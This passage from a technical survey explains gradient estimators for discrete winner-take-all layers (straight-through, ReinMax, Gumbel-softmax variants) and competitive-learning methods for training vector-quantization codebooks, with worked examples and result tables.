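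Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss reduces the scatter. Since y_k − p_k averages to zero, the baseline doesn't change the average estimate. In the example, subtracting the expected loss of 1.1 lowers the standard deviation across the three scores together from 1.65 to 1.11. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, derived the best baseline for a yes-or-no neuron. This baseline is a weighted average of the losses, with weights specific to the neuron, and a network can track it with two running averages.

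### Straight-through: using the slope at the winner

A backward pass through the later layers gives more information than the loss alone. It yields the slope s_i of the loss with respect to each output y_i, measured at the one-hot vector that the layer produced. The straight-through estimator sends these slopes on through the derivative of the softmax, as if the layer had output the probabilities:

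g_k = p_k (s_k − Σ_i p_i s_i).

We write S(p) for the vector with these entries because other estimators apply the same formula to different probabilities. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass.

It takes one line of code to implement. The layer outputs y + p − stop(p), where stop returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel and leave the one-hot vector y. In the backward pass, only the middle term, p, contributes a gradient. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues use this construction to give any hard operation a smooth substitute gradient.

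Bengio and colleagues named the method and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Their preferred version was cruder than the formula above because it copied the gradient from a neuron's output to its score and left out the derivative of the probability. Networks with a codebook similarly copy the gradient past the whole codebook. Bengio and colleagues tested their version on MNIST with 2,000 yes-or-no neurons, each active for about 10% of inputs, that switched other units on and off. The network trained with straight-through misclassified 1.39% of test images, compared with 1.89% for REINFORCE and 1.60% for a network with ordinary rectified units as switches. REINFORCE also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the switches than for the rest of the network.

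In the three-unit example, the loss can be written as (0·y₁ + 1·y₂ + 2·y₃)². Its slopes are (0, 0, 0) when unit 1 wins, (0, 2, 4) when unit 2 wins and (0, 4, 8) when unit 3 wins. The average straight-through estimate is (−0.49, 0.126, 0.364), while the exact gradient is (−0.55, −0.03, 0.58). The estimate has the wrong sign for the second unit, so gradient descent would lower that unit's score when it should raise it.

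The error arises because straight-through extends the slopes in a straight line, while the actual loss is curved. The average slope is 1.4, and the second unit's value of 1 is above the average value of 0.7, so a straight line would give that unit an above-average loss. Its actual loss is 1, which is below the average of 1.1.

A gradient estimate with the wrong sign can stop training from reaching the best solution. In *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained 128 random bits to minimize the average of |x − 0.45|^c, where x is a bit's value. The best solution sets every bit to 0, but straight-through performed poorly with exponents of 1.5, 2 and 3. The slope explains why for c = 2. It is 2(x − 0.45), which equals 1.1 at x = 1 and −0.9 at x = 0. If a bit is 1 with probability q, the average slope is 2q − 0.9, which is negative when q is below 0.45. Gradient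 descent then raises q, so the bit settles near q = 0.45 instead of 0. Bengio and colleagues had written that straight-through has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this counterexample has only one layer.

The result also depends on how the designer writes the loss. If x is a bit, x² = x, so (x − 0.45)² has the same values as 0.1x + 0.2025. Straight-through fails with the first formula and is exact with the second, because it is unbiased when the loss is linear in the layer's output. Gourevitch and colleagues note that the true gradient depends only on the losses at one-hot vectors, whereas estimators that use slopes also depend on how the loss behaves between them. In a neural network, the later layers determine that behaviour, so the designer can't simply choose the linear version.

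Another option is to pass the probabilities themselves to the later layers, which then receive a blend of code vectors. In the example, the blended value is 0.7 and its loss is 0.49, which is lower than the expected loss of 1.1 by 0.61, the variance of the winner's value. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), which uses such blends to train an image generator, shows more generally that for smooth losses the bias depends on how widely the code vectors scatter around their average. In the example, the gradient of the blended loss equals the average straight-through estimate and has no variance. But the later layers then train on blends they will not receive in normal use, and the code no longer limits the information that reaches them.

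### ReinMax: using the slope at both ends

Liu and colleagues worked out what straight-through approximates. They began by rewriting the exact gradient in terms of differences between losses:

∂L/∂a_k = Σ_i (∂p_i/∂a_k) Σ_j p_j (ℓ_i − ℓ_j).

Unit j is the winner, and unit i is one that could have won instead. A single forward pass gives ℓ_j but not ℓ_i. Replacing the difference ℓ_i − ℓ_j with s_i − s_j, where both slopes are measured at winner j, gives exactly the average straight-through estimate. The proof covers only a layer that draws its winner at random and uses a temperature of 1 in the backward pass, not one that always picks the highest score.

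Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, give a geometric explanation. As the layer's output moves gradually from the one-hot vector for unit j to the one for unit i, the total change in the loss is the area under the curve of its slope. Straight-through uses the starting slope for the whole path, so it replaces this area with a rectangle. In the example, the slope rises from 2 to 4 between unit 2 and unit 3. The true area is 3, the difference between losses of 1 and 4, but the rectangle has an area of 2.

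The trapezoidal rule uses the average of the slopes at both ends, (2 + 4)/2 = 3, which is correct here. It is exact whenever the slope changes along a straight line, as it does for any quadratic loss. Liu and colleagues built this rule into an estimator called ReinMax:

g = 2·S((p + y)/2) − ½·S(p).

The first term in ReinMax applies the straight-through formula to probabilities halfway between p and the one-hot output y. ReinMax needs no second derivatives and takes the same computation as straight-through, one forward and one backward pass. Each draw measures the slope at only one end, but over many draws each unit wins some of the time, so the average includes the slopes at both ends.

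Gourevitch and colleagues found a simpler form of the same estimator:

g_k = ½·p_k (s_k − Σ_i p_i s_i) + ½·(y_k − p_k)(s_w − Σ_i p_i s_i).

The first half is the straight-through estimator. The second half resembles REINFORCE but uses a quantity computed from the slopes instead of the loss. It also reintroduces some of REINFORCE's variance, because its factor y_k − p_k changes sign depending on whether unit k wins.

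The estimators compare as follows in the three-unit example. The standard deviation takes all three scores together.

| Estimator | If unit 2 wins | If unit 3 wins | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (−2, −1.2, 3.2) | (−0.55, −0.03, 0.58) | 1.65 |
| REINFORCE, baseline of 1.1 | (0.05, −0.07, 0.02) | (−1.45, −0.87, 2.32) | (−0.55, −0.03, 0.58) | 1.11 |
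| Straight-through | (−0.7, 0.18, 0.52) | (−1.4, 0.36, 1.04) | (−0.49, 0.126, 0.364) | 0.70 |
| ReinMax | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−2, −0.6, 2.6) | (−0.55, −0.03, 0.58) | 1.30 |

ReinMax's estimates average to the true gradient because the loss is quadratic, but they scatter almost twice as widely as those of straight-through. Averaging N draws gives a mean squared error of 0.075 + 0.484/N for straight-through and 1.698/N for ReinMax. Straight-through therefore has the lower error with up to 16 draws, despite its wrong sign, and ReinMax has the lower error with more.

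More elaborate rules for the area have not improved on the trapezoid. Wang and Bui tried different weights for the two slopes, from using only one to overweighting either. Training worked best with about equal weights for all three code shapes they tested. Simpson's rule would also need the slope halfway between two one-hot vectors, an input the layer never produces. A cubic curve would need second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

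### Gumbel noise and temperature

A layer can also sample its winner by adding noise to the scores. For each unit i, it draws u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes G_i = −ln(−ln u_i), then picks the unit with the highest a_i + G_i. This noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each unit wins with exactly its softmax probability.

The noisy scores suggest a different derivative for the backward pass. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator passes the one-hot winner forward, and for the backward pass it computes q = softmax((a + G)/T) from the same noise:

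g = S(q)/T.

Straight-through Gumbel-softmax takes one forward and one backward pass. Plain Gumbel-softmax passes the blend q forward as well, which gives an unbiased gradient of the loss the network would have if its layer always output blends. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, prefer estimators that leave the forward pass unchanged. Errors from blending then don't build up through the later layers, and the network can skip the computations for units that output 0.

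The temperature T trades bias against variance. At a low temperature, q is almost one-hot and changes only when the two highest noisy scores nearly tie. Half of that change happens on each side of the tie, with a different unit winning on each side, so the estimator weights the slopes at the two units equally. This is the trapezoidal rule again, and the average estimate approaches that of ReinMax as T approaches 0. But the variance grows without limit, because the few draws with a near-tie make contributions proportional to 1/T and the rest contribute almost nothing. A higher temperature spreads the gradient over more draws but increases the bias.

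Some designers change the temperature during training. One experiment in *Beyond Softmax* (2025) starts the temperature at 1 and lowers it exponentially to 0.5, while the forward pass uses one-hot vectors throughout.

Lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the bias of straight-through or ReinMax, because neither approximation relies on a low temperature. Raising it above 1 smooths their estimates and makes training more stable, but reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried nine temperatures between 0.1 and 5 on four code shapes. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax worked best at temperatures of 1 or below, while straight-through and ReinMax worked best at 1 or above. A temperature that suits one method may therefore not suit another.

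Paulus and colleagues found a way to remove some of the variance without increasing the bias. Many different noise values lead to the same winner. Each gives a different q, although the forward pass and the slopes are identical. Their Gumbel-Rao estimator therefore draws the winner first, then draws K sets of noise that would have produced it, and averages S(q)/T over them. If unit w has won, the noisy scores are

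- for the winner, −ln E_w + ln Z
- for every other unit j, −ln(E_j/exp(a_j) + E_w/Z)

where Z = Σ_i exp(a_i) and the E's are independent random numbers from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The extra term E_j/exp(a_j) keeps every loser below the winner.

The estimate has the same average as the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate, and its variance is never higher. With batches of B inputs, the variance is V₁/(BK) + V₂/B, where V₁ comes from the noise and V₂ from the choice of the winner. Raising K reduces only the first term, while a larger batch reduces both, so the method helps most when batches are small.

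Gumbel-Rao needs no extra passes through the network, but it must generate and store K sets of noise. In a small problem with 128 binary choices, Liu and colleagues measured 6.6 seconds per epoch and 3 gigabytes of memory with K = 1,000, compared with 0.2 seconds and about 5 megabytes for straight-through. In an autoencoder, where the other layers take most of the time, an epoch took 5.4 seconds with Gumbel-Rao and 5.2 with straight-through.

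Paulus and colleagues expected Gumbel-Rao to make lower temperatures practical, because variance is the main obstacle to using them. The settings that Wang and Bui used, most of them from a search by Liu and colleagues, don't show this. Across six code shapes, the temperatures chosen for Gumbel-Rao ranged from 0.3 to 2, and none was lower than the temperature chosen for straight-through Gumbel-softmax on the same shape.

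REDGE, a newer method by Gourevitch and colleagues, replaces the single softmax with a series of steps borrowed from diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It starts with random Gaussian numbers x. At each step it computes softmax(a + αx/σ²), where α and σ set the amounts of signal and noise, and moves x towards the result. This formula is the exact denoising function for one-hot vectors, whereas most diffusion models have to learn theirs. With a single step, REDGE reduces to straight-through, and a variant of it reduces to ReinMax. In their experiments, REDGE generally matched or beat earlier estimators. The amount of noise at the last step acts as a temperature. When it is very small, the output is nearly constant except at sharp boundaries, and the gradient again becomes uninformative.

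### Reducing the variance of ReinMax

Wang and Bui measured the spread of ReinMax's gradient estimates in an autoencoder with four groups of eight units, using 1,024 draws with the same inputs and weights. The standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. They suspected that the term S((p + y)/2) caused the extra variance, because its probabilities depend on the random winner y. When they replaced y in that term with a fixed one-hot vector for the highest-scoring unit, the standard deviation fell to 2.9. This confirmed the source of the variance, but it also made the estimator too biased to use in training.

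Their first practical solution, ReinMax-Rao, uses Gumbel-Rao for the noisy term. Let b be the scores ln((p + y)/2), whose softmax is (p + y)/2, and let R(b) be the Gumbel-Rao estimate for those scores. Then

g = 2·R(b) − ½·S(p).

The substitution is based on the idea that straight-through and Gumbel-Rao approximate the same gradient. The two estimators don't have exactly the same average, so ReinMax-Rao has more bias than ReinMax, though it has lower variance.

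ReinMax-CV tries to reduce the variance without adding bias by using a control variate, a quantity whose noise resembles that of the estimate and whose average is known. Subtracting the quantity removes some of the noise, and adding back its average keeps the estimate centred. The control variate here is C(b), a straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate from a single draw of noise, and R(b) stands in for its average:

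g = 2·[S((p + y)/2) − η·C(b) + η·R(b)] − ½·S(p).

The number η sets the strength of the correction. Both estimators need one forward and one backward pass, plus the K sets of noise for R(b). Wang and Bui used K = 100 and report that methods that use this averaging generally took about three times as long as the others.

Wang and Bui compared the average of many estimates with the exact gradient, which is practical to compute for a code with only 4,096 combinations. ReinMax's average was closest in direction to the exact gradient, followed by those of ReinMax-CV and ReinMax-Rao, and all three were closer than the older estimators. In theory, ReinMax-CV should have matched ReinMax. Wang and Bui think it probably didn't because the available implementation of Gumbel-Rao uses a shortcut that leaves out part of a derivative.

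### Results for six code shapes

To find out which estimator trains best, Wang and Bui used variational autoencoders, networks that encode an image and rebuild it from the code. Each had a grouped one-hot code and trained on MNIST digits for 160 epochs in batches of 100. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for choosing winners with unequal probabilities. These are the losses on test images, where lower is better:

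| Code shape | Straight-through | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Gumbel-Rao | ReinMax | ReinMax-Rao | ReinMax-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 groups of 8 | 137.01 | 128.72 | 127.62 | 127.27 | 126.60 | 126.63 |
| 24 groups of 4 | 113.63 | 103.80 | 102.88 | 102.26 | 103.31 | 102.45 |
| 16 groups of 8 | 114.81 | 101.37 | 102.07 | 100.73 | 100.74 | 100.16 |
| 12 groups of 16 | 114.46 | 102.71 | 111.28 | 100.86 | 100.32 | 100.57 |
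| 8 groups of 64 | 115.45 | 106.03 | 113.71 | 103.35 | 102.76 | 102.96 |
| 30 groups of 10 | 136.45 | 101.74 | 103.97 | 100.80 | 101.01 | 100.49 |

Straight-through was worst on every shape, even though its estimates scatter much less than ReinMax's. Switching to ReinMax reduced the loss by 10 to 14 on the first five shapes. Low variance can't make up for a bias this large, because averaging more inputs reduces scatter but not bias.

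Among the three ReinMax estimators, the best choice depended on group size. In the four middle rows, which all have a capacity of 48 bits, plain ReinMax had the lowest loss with groups of four. ReinMax-CV, the compromise, was best with groups of eight, and ReinMax-Rao, which has the lowest variance of the three, was best with groups of 16 and 64. This is likely because each unit in a large group wins less often, which makes the part of ReinMax that depends on the winner noisier. Wang and Bui similarly conclude that low variance matters more in complex, high-dimensional problems and low bias matters more in simple ones.

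These last differences are small. The new estimators improved on ReinMax by at most 0.7, and Wang and Bui give an uncertainty of 0.1 to 0.3 for most results. Some of the improvement could also come from extra tuning, because they searched for the best settings for their own methods but took the settings for the older ones from Liu and colleagues. ReinMax-CV also has an additional setting, η, to tune.

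Two of the older results look unreliable. Gumbel-Rao's loss with 12 groups of 16 has an uncertainty of 6.7, which suggests that some runs failed. For straight-through with 30 groups of 10, Wang and Bui report a training loss of 136.73, while Liu and colleagues found 112.63 with nearly the same setup. Straight-through comes last for this shape with either number, but its gap to the other methods may be much smaller than the table shows.

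Liu and colleagues also compared ReinMax with improved versions of REINFORCE on autoencoders with binary codes. The strongest of these, RODEO, reached a training loss of 100.46 on MNIST, compared with 97.83 for ReinMax. The gap was wider on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, where RODEO reached 115.01 and ReinMax 107.51. REINFORCE and RODEO did better than ReinMax on simpler problems, with few random choices or large batches. The three-unit example fits this pattern, since REINFORCE with a baseline has the correct average and less variance than ReinMax.

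### Which derivative to use for yes-or-no neurons

Copying the gradient unchanged, as Bengio and colleagues did, can work much less well in other networks. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (Dou, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) simulated hardware in which each neuron switches on at random, for example when a single electron enters a tiny semiconductor structure. The networks classified MNIST digits using one hidden layer of 400 such neurons. The neurons switched on or off separately instead of competing, but this hard switching creates the same zero derivative as choosing a winner.

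When Dou and colleagues copied the gradient unchanged through the hidden layer, accuracy stayed below about 93%, even with many repeated trials of each neuron. When they multiplied the gradient by p(1 − p), the derivative of the probability that a neuron switches on, accuracy reached about 97.5%. The second method is the binary version of the straight-through formula S(p), although they use the name "straight-through" only for the first. Their results are therefore evidence against copying the gradient unchanged, but not against straight-through in general.

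Because p may not be measurable on real hardware, they also tested an estimator that needs only the neuron's outputs. It runs each neuron K times and uses h(1 − h), where h is the fraction of trials in which the neuron switched on. With this estimator in the hidden layer, the network reached about 98% with a few trials per neuron. On average, h(1 − h) equals p(1 − p) multiplied by 1 − 1/K, so the estimate averages half the correct derivative with two trials and is zero with one. For competing units, the estimator becomes S(h), where h is the share of trials each unit wins. After a single trial, h is one-hot and S(h) is zero, so without some smoothing this layer also needs at least two trials for each input.

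In 2013, however, Bengio and colleagues got better results without the factor p(1 − p). Their neurons were on for only about 10% of inputs, and at p = 0.1 the factor is 0.09, which leaves little of the gradient. Dou and colleagues also used one learning rate for all their methods, although the gradient is at least four times larger when copied than when multiplied by p(1 − p). Tuning the learning rate separately for each method might have narrowed the gap.

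## Training code vectors by moving winners toward their inputs

Competitive learning is older than gradient estimation and does not need to differentiate the choice of winner. The layer finds the winner for an input, moves the winner's weights part of the way toward that input, and leaves the losers' weights unchanged.

### The rule and its link to k-means

Rumelhart and Zipser adopted a rule that von der Malsburg had proposed in 1973. Each input is a pattern of active and inactive lines, and each unit has positive weights that sum to 1. After a win, the rule takes a fraction g of each of the winner's weights and divides the total equally among the active lines. If n lines are active, and c_i is 1 for an active line and 0 for an inactive one, the winner's weights change by

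Δw_i = g(c_i/n − w_i).

Suppose the winner has weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the first two input lines are active, and g = 0.2. The rule removes a fifth of each weight, 0.2 in total, and divides that equally between the two active lines, adding 0.1 to each of their weights. The new weights are (0.42, 0.18, 0.16, 0.24), a fifth of the way from the old weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).

For inputs and code vectors of any kind, the rule becomes

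e ← e + a(x − e),

where e is the winning code vector, x is the input and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Since the gradient of ½‖x − e‖² with respect to e is e − x, this is also a step of gradient descent on the squared error of vector quantization.

K-means, a standard clustering method, reduces the same error. It assigns every data point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Harvey Mudd College's *Competitive Learning Networks* describes competitive learning as a similar clustering algorithm. Competitive learning differs mainly in handling one point at a time.

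For example, suppose two code vectors start at e₁ = (2, 2) and e₂ = (4, 2), and the layer receives four points in turn. The first point, (0, 0), is at squared distance 8 from e₁ and 20 from e₂, so e₁ wins and, with a = ½, moves halfway to the point.

| Input | Winner | Winner's new position, a = ½ | Winner's new position, a = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | e₁ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (4, 4) | e₂ | (4, 3) | (4, 4) |
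| (0, 2) | e₁ | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |
| (6, 4) | e₂ | (5, 3.5) | (5, 4) |

In the last column, n is the number of times the code vector has won so far. The first win replaces its starting position with the input, and each later win updates an average, so the code vector is then always the mean of the inputs it has won. After one pass, both code vectors match the k-means solution exactly here, because every point would have the same winner on a second pass. If some points changed winners, the averages would still include points that now belong to the other code vector.

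With a fixed learning rate, the code vectors never fully settle. For example, presenting (0, 0) again would move e₁ from (0.5, 1.5) to (0.25, 0.75). Designers can lower the rate over time to reduce this movement, but a fixed rate has an advantage when the inputs keep changing, because old inputs gradually lose influence.

Rumelhart and Zipser also worked out where the weights stop changing on average. If all patterns have the same number of active lines, each weight becomes proportional to the probability that its line is active when the unit wins. The unit's weight vector is then proportional to the average of the patterns it wins, as a k-means centre is the average of its points. If the patterns don't form clear groups, the unit that wins a given pattern can keep changing.

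In Rumelhart and Zipser's model, the unit with the largest weighted sum wins. This isn't always the unit whose weight vector is nearest the input, because vectors whose weights sum to 1 can still differ in length. For example, (1, 0) has a length of 1, but (0.5, 0.5) has a length of about 0.71. They acknowledged that their geometric picture was approximate for this reason.

Competitive learning also shares the main weakness of k-means, sensitivity to starting positions. If e₂ had started at (20, 20), it would never have moved, because e₁ would have won all four points and settled around their average, (2.5, 2.5). The squared error per point would have been 9.5 instead of 1.

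### Learning from spikes and other local signals

In some models of the brain, neurons communicate through brief pulses called spikes. When a neuron fires, each incoming connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fired shortly before, and weaker otherwise. In a WTA circuit, a rule of this kind can fit a mixture model, in which one of K hidden causes produces each input. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximization, alternates between computing the probability of each cause for each input and re-estimating the properties of each cause from the inputs, weighted by those probabilities. In the circuit, each neuron represents one cause, and its score is the log probability of that cause and the input together. For the first step, the softmax of the scores gives the probability of each cause, and the circuit uses these probabilities to draw one neuron to fire. For the second step, the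 rule changes the winning neuron's weight w from each input line by η(exp(−w) − 1) if the line was active just before, and by −η if it was not, where η is a small learning rate. If the line is active in a fraction P of the neuron's wins, the average change is η(P·exp(−w) − 1). This is zero when w = ln P, the logarithm of the estimate that the second step requires.

These rules are local: each connection changes using only signals in its own layer, so no error has to travel back from the network's output. Shinozaki (2020), in *Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Method using Hierarchical Competitive Learning*, tested local learning on ImageNet photographs. Three convolutional layers learned by competition without labels, and gradient descent then trained only the final layer, which assigned each image to one of 1,000 classes. The correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions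 for 73.8% of test images. Earlier work had found error rates of 82.5% for feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, and 40.2% for ordinary backpropagation. The networks had different architectures, so the differences in error rate aren't due to the learning rules alone.

Shinozaki suggests that competitive learning captures features of the input in general, whereas backpropagation selects the ones useful for the task. A deep network can use competitive learning to place the code vectors and backpropagation to train the layers around them.

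### The vector-quantized autoencoder

The best-known network of this kind is the vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An encoder turns an image x into a grid of vectors. The layer replaces each vector z with its nearest code vector e, and a decoder uses the code vectors to produce a reconstruction x̂. With a single vector, the loss is

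‖x − x̂‖² + ‖stop(z) − e‖² + β‖z − stop(e)‖².

Because stop blocks the gradient, each term trains different parts of the network:

| Term | Decoder | Encoder | Code vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖² | Yes | Yes, through a copied gradient | No |
| Codebook loss, ‖stop(z) − e‖² | No | No | Yes |
| Commitment loss, β‖z − stop(e)‖² | No | Yes | No |

Gradient descent on the codebook loss is a form of competitive learning. The gradient with respect to the winner e is 2(e − z), so a step with learning rate η moves e by 2η(z − e), toward z.

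The reconstruction loss reaches the encoder through a version of the straight-through estimator. Backpropagation through the decoder gives the gradient at its input, e, and the network copies this gradient to the encoder's output, z. The copy bypasses the codebook, so the code vectors receive no gradient from the reconstruction loss.

The commitment loss pulls the encoder's outputs toward their code vectors. Otherwise, the outputs could grow without limit if the code vectors moved too slowly to follow them. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results did not vary for values between 0.1 and 2.

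On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per colour value, close to the 4.51 of an autoencoder with continuous codes. An autoencoder trained with VIMCO, an earlier method for discrete codes that reduces gradient variance by drawing many samples, needed 5.14.

Many later networks replace the codebook loss with a running average. *Generative Models* (2026) presents this as an alternative way to train the codebook, and *Arch-VQ* (2025), which encodes neural network designs, uses it for stability. If a code vector wins n encoder outputs in a batch, the update is

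- N ← γN + (1 − γ)n
- m ← γm + (1 − γ)(sum of the n outputs)
- e = m/N

where N is a smoothed count of wins and γ is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

e ← e + a(z̄ − e), with a = (1 − γ)n/N,

where z̄ is the average of the n outputs and N is the updated count. This is competitive learning again, with a rate that depends on how often the code has been winning. A code that wins the same number of outputs in every batch has N = n and moves 1% of the way to z̄. If it then wins nothing for 100 batches, N falls to 37% of its old value, and its next step covers 2.7% of the distance. During those 100 batches, m and N shrink by the same factor and e stays still, so the running average can't revive a dead code.

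### What the copied gradient leaves out

The copied gradient is the slope of the loss at e, not at z. For a given slope at e, the reconstruction loss therefore pushes every z in e's cell, the region of points closer to e than to any other code vector, by the same amount in the same direction, while the push from the commitment loss depends on where z lies.

This matters less when the cells are small. Fang and colleagues show that if the loss is smooth, the squared difference between the gradients at z and e is at most proportional to ‖z − e‖².

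Using a more accurate gradient at z does not necessarily improve reconstructions. In *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of computing this gradient on ImageNet with 8,192 code vectors. The first used second derivatives to estimate it, and the second ran the decoder an extra time on the unquantized z to calculate it exactly. Both made reconstructions worse, raising r-FID from 19.0 with copying to 35.6 with the estimate and 25.4 with the exact gradient. Fifty and colleagues suggest that this happened because the encoder was training as part of an ordinary autoencoder while the decoder was training on code vectors.

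Their rotation trick keeps the gradient at e but turns it according to the position of z. The forward pass treats the code vector as a rotated and rescaled copy of the encoder's output:

e = (‖e‖/‖z‖)·R·z,

where R is the rotation that turns z to point in the same direction as e. The backward pass treats R and the scale factor as constants. If the gradient at e is g, the encoder receives

(‖e‖/‖z‖)·Rᵀ·g,

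where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The angle between the gradient and z is then the same as the angle between g and e.

For example, let e = (5, 0), with two encoder outputs in its cell, (4, 3) and (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, so the scale factor is 1. If the copied gradient moves each output by (1, 0), away from the origin, the outputs land at (5, 3) and (5, −3), still 6 apart. The rotation trick instead moves each output along the line from the origin through that output, to (4.8, 3.6) and (4.8, −3.6), which are 7.2 apart. If the step is (−1, 0), copying again leaves them 6 apart, but the rotation trick leaves them 4.8 apart. Spreading the outputs can push some into the cells of unused codes, while pulling them together reduces quantization error.

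These effects depend on where the origin is. In a cell far from the origin, all vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the rotation trick is almost the same as copying the gradient. Close to the origin, z and e can be more than 90 degrees apart. When they are, the trick turns the gradient too far, and Fifty and colleagues expect it to do worse than copying.

In all the ImageNet comparisons below, the rotation trick improved r-FID:

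| Network and number of codes | r-FID, copied | r-FID, rotated | Codes in use, copied | Codes in use, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE, 1,024 | 106.1 | 85.7 | 100% | 97% |
| VQ-VAE, 8,192 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 100% | 99% |
| VQGAN, 1,024 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 95% | 98% |
| VQGAN, 8,192 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 15% | 86% |
| VQGAN, 16,384 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2% | 27% |
| ViT-VQGAN, 8,192 | 29.2 | 11.2 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

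VQGAN and ViT-VQGAN are later variants of the VQ-VAE that also train against a second network, which is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. The relative gains were largest for the VQGAN that used 2% of its codes and the ViT-VQGAN that used 0.3%, so much of the benefit there may come from reviving unused codes. But r-FID also improved in the first three rows, where almost all codes were already in use. The first row's result is mixed, because reconstruction loss on test images rose from 0.115 to 0.122.

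Fifty and colleagues also report that quantization error often fell by a factor of ten or more. That figure is harder to interpret because, as Fang and colleagues point out, multiplying all the encoder's outputs by a number s multiplies the lowest achievable squared error by s². Shrinking the outputs to a tenth of their size can therefore cut the error to a hundredth without making the coding more precise.

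*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that code vectors lag behind an encoder that keeps changing. The method copies the gradient to z as usual but also sends a small share of it to the winning code vector, which then learns directly from reconstruction errors. The share is 2/d, where d is the number of vectors in the batch, so the method has no extra setting to tune, unlike an earlier correction of the same kind.

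Lu and colleagues combine this with a rule that also moves losing code vectors toward the input, each by an amount proportional to exp(−‖z − e‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the effect fades with distance. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the full method used nearly all its codes and reconstructed images better than standard variants. Those results combine both changes, so they don't show how much the new gradient contributed.

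### Soft competition with a falling temperature

Deterministic annealing also lets losing code vectors learn, but it makes the competition stricter over time. Every code vector receives a share of every input, with the weight

q_k(x) = exp(−‖x − e_k‖²/T) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − e_j‖²/T),

and moves to the weighted average of the inputs. The weights are a softmax of the negative squared distances. At a very high temperature, every code vector therefore moves to the overall mean of the data, wherever it started. As T approaches 0, the method becomes k-means.

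The code vectors do not separate gradually from the start. They coincide until T falls to a critical value, then split. The critical value follows from a short calculation:

1. Centre the data at 0 and place two code vectors at δ and −δ, where δ is a very small vector.
2. The difference between the squared distances from x to the two code vectors is 4x·δ, so the first code vector's weight is 1/(1 + exp(−4x·δ/T)), or about ½ + x·δ/T.
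3. The weighted average of the inputs is then about 2Cδ/T, where C is the covariance matrix of the data.
4. If δ points along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, each update multiplies it by 2λ/T. The separation shrinks if T is above 2λ and grows if T is below it.

The first split therefore comes at T = 2λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue, and follows the direction in which the data vary most. If the exponent were −‖x − e‖²/(2T) instead, the first split would come at T = λ.

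The simplest case has half the data at −1 and half at +1. The variance is 1, so the critical temperature is 2. With code vectors at e and −e, the weighted average works out to tanh(2e/T), and the code vectors stop moving when e = tanh(2e/T). For T of 2 or more, the only solution is e = 0. Below 2, the code vectors move apart and approach the two clusters:

| Temperature | Final positions of the two code vectors |
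|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 |
| 1.9 | −0.38 and 0.38 |
| 1.5 | −0.78 and 0.78 |
| 1 | −0.96 and 0.96 |
| 0.5 | −0.999 and 0.999 |

If the variance within each cluster is, say, 0.01 and there are more than two code vectors, those in the same cluster stay together after the first split. They separate only when the temperature falls to about twice that variance, near T = 0.02. As the temperature falls, the code vectors therefore split along large divisions in the data before small ones.

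Annealing also works one input at a time. The update in *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering* (2021) closely resembles the running average for a VQ-VAE codebook, but it counts fractional wins instead of whole ones. In *Annealing Optimization for Progressive Learning with Stochastic Approximation*, Mavridis and Baras (2022) developed a version that adds units during training. They report that it helps avoid poor local optima and depends less on the starting conditions.

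*Annealed Multiple Choice Learning* (Perera, Letzelter and colleagues, 2024) applies annealing to networks with several output heads, each of which makes a guess. The guesses act as code vectors whose positions depend on the input. Ordinary winner-take-all training updates only the head with the lowest error. The annealed version divides each update among the heads using the weights above, then lowers the temperature. The critical temperature also depends on the input, so the guesses split earlier for inputs with more varied possible answers.

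They compared the two methods on ten regression datasets, using five heads and measuring the squared error of the best guess. Annealing had the lower average error on seven datasets. The other three were small, with at most 1,599 examples, and many of the differences were within the spread between runs. On a dataset of building energy use, annealing reduced the error from 1.25 ± 1.25 to 0.28 ± 0.09, which suggests that some of the ordinary runs had ended in poor optima.

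In a test on separating the voices of two speakers, annealing raised the average quality score from 16.30 to 16.85 decibels and cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.59 to 0.13. With three speakers, the scores were about equal, at 10.06 for ordinary training and 10.00 for annealing. The main benefit seems to be fewer bad runs rather than a higher top score. However, the temperature schedule needs tuning, and slow cooling can lengthen training. Annealing also doesn't guarantee the best solution, as Perera and colleagues only conjecture that sufficiently slow cooling would keep the network at the optimum.

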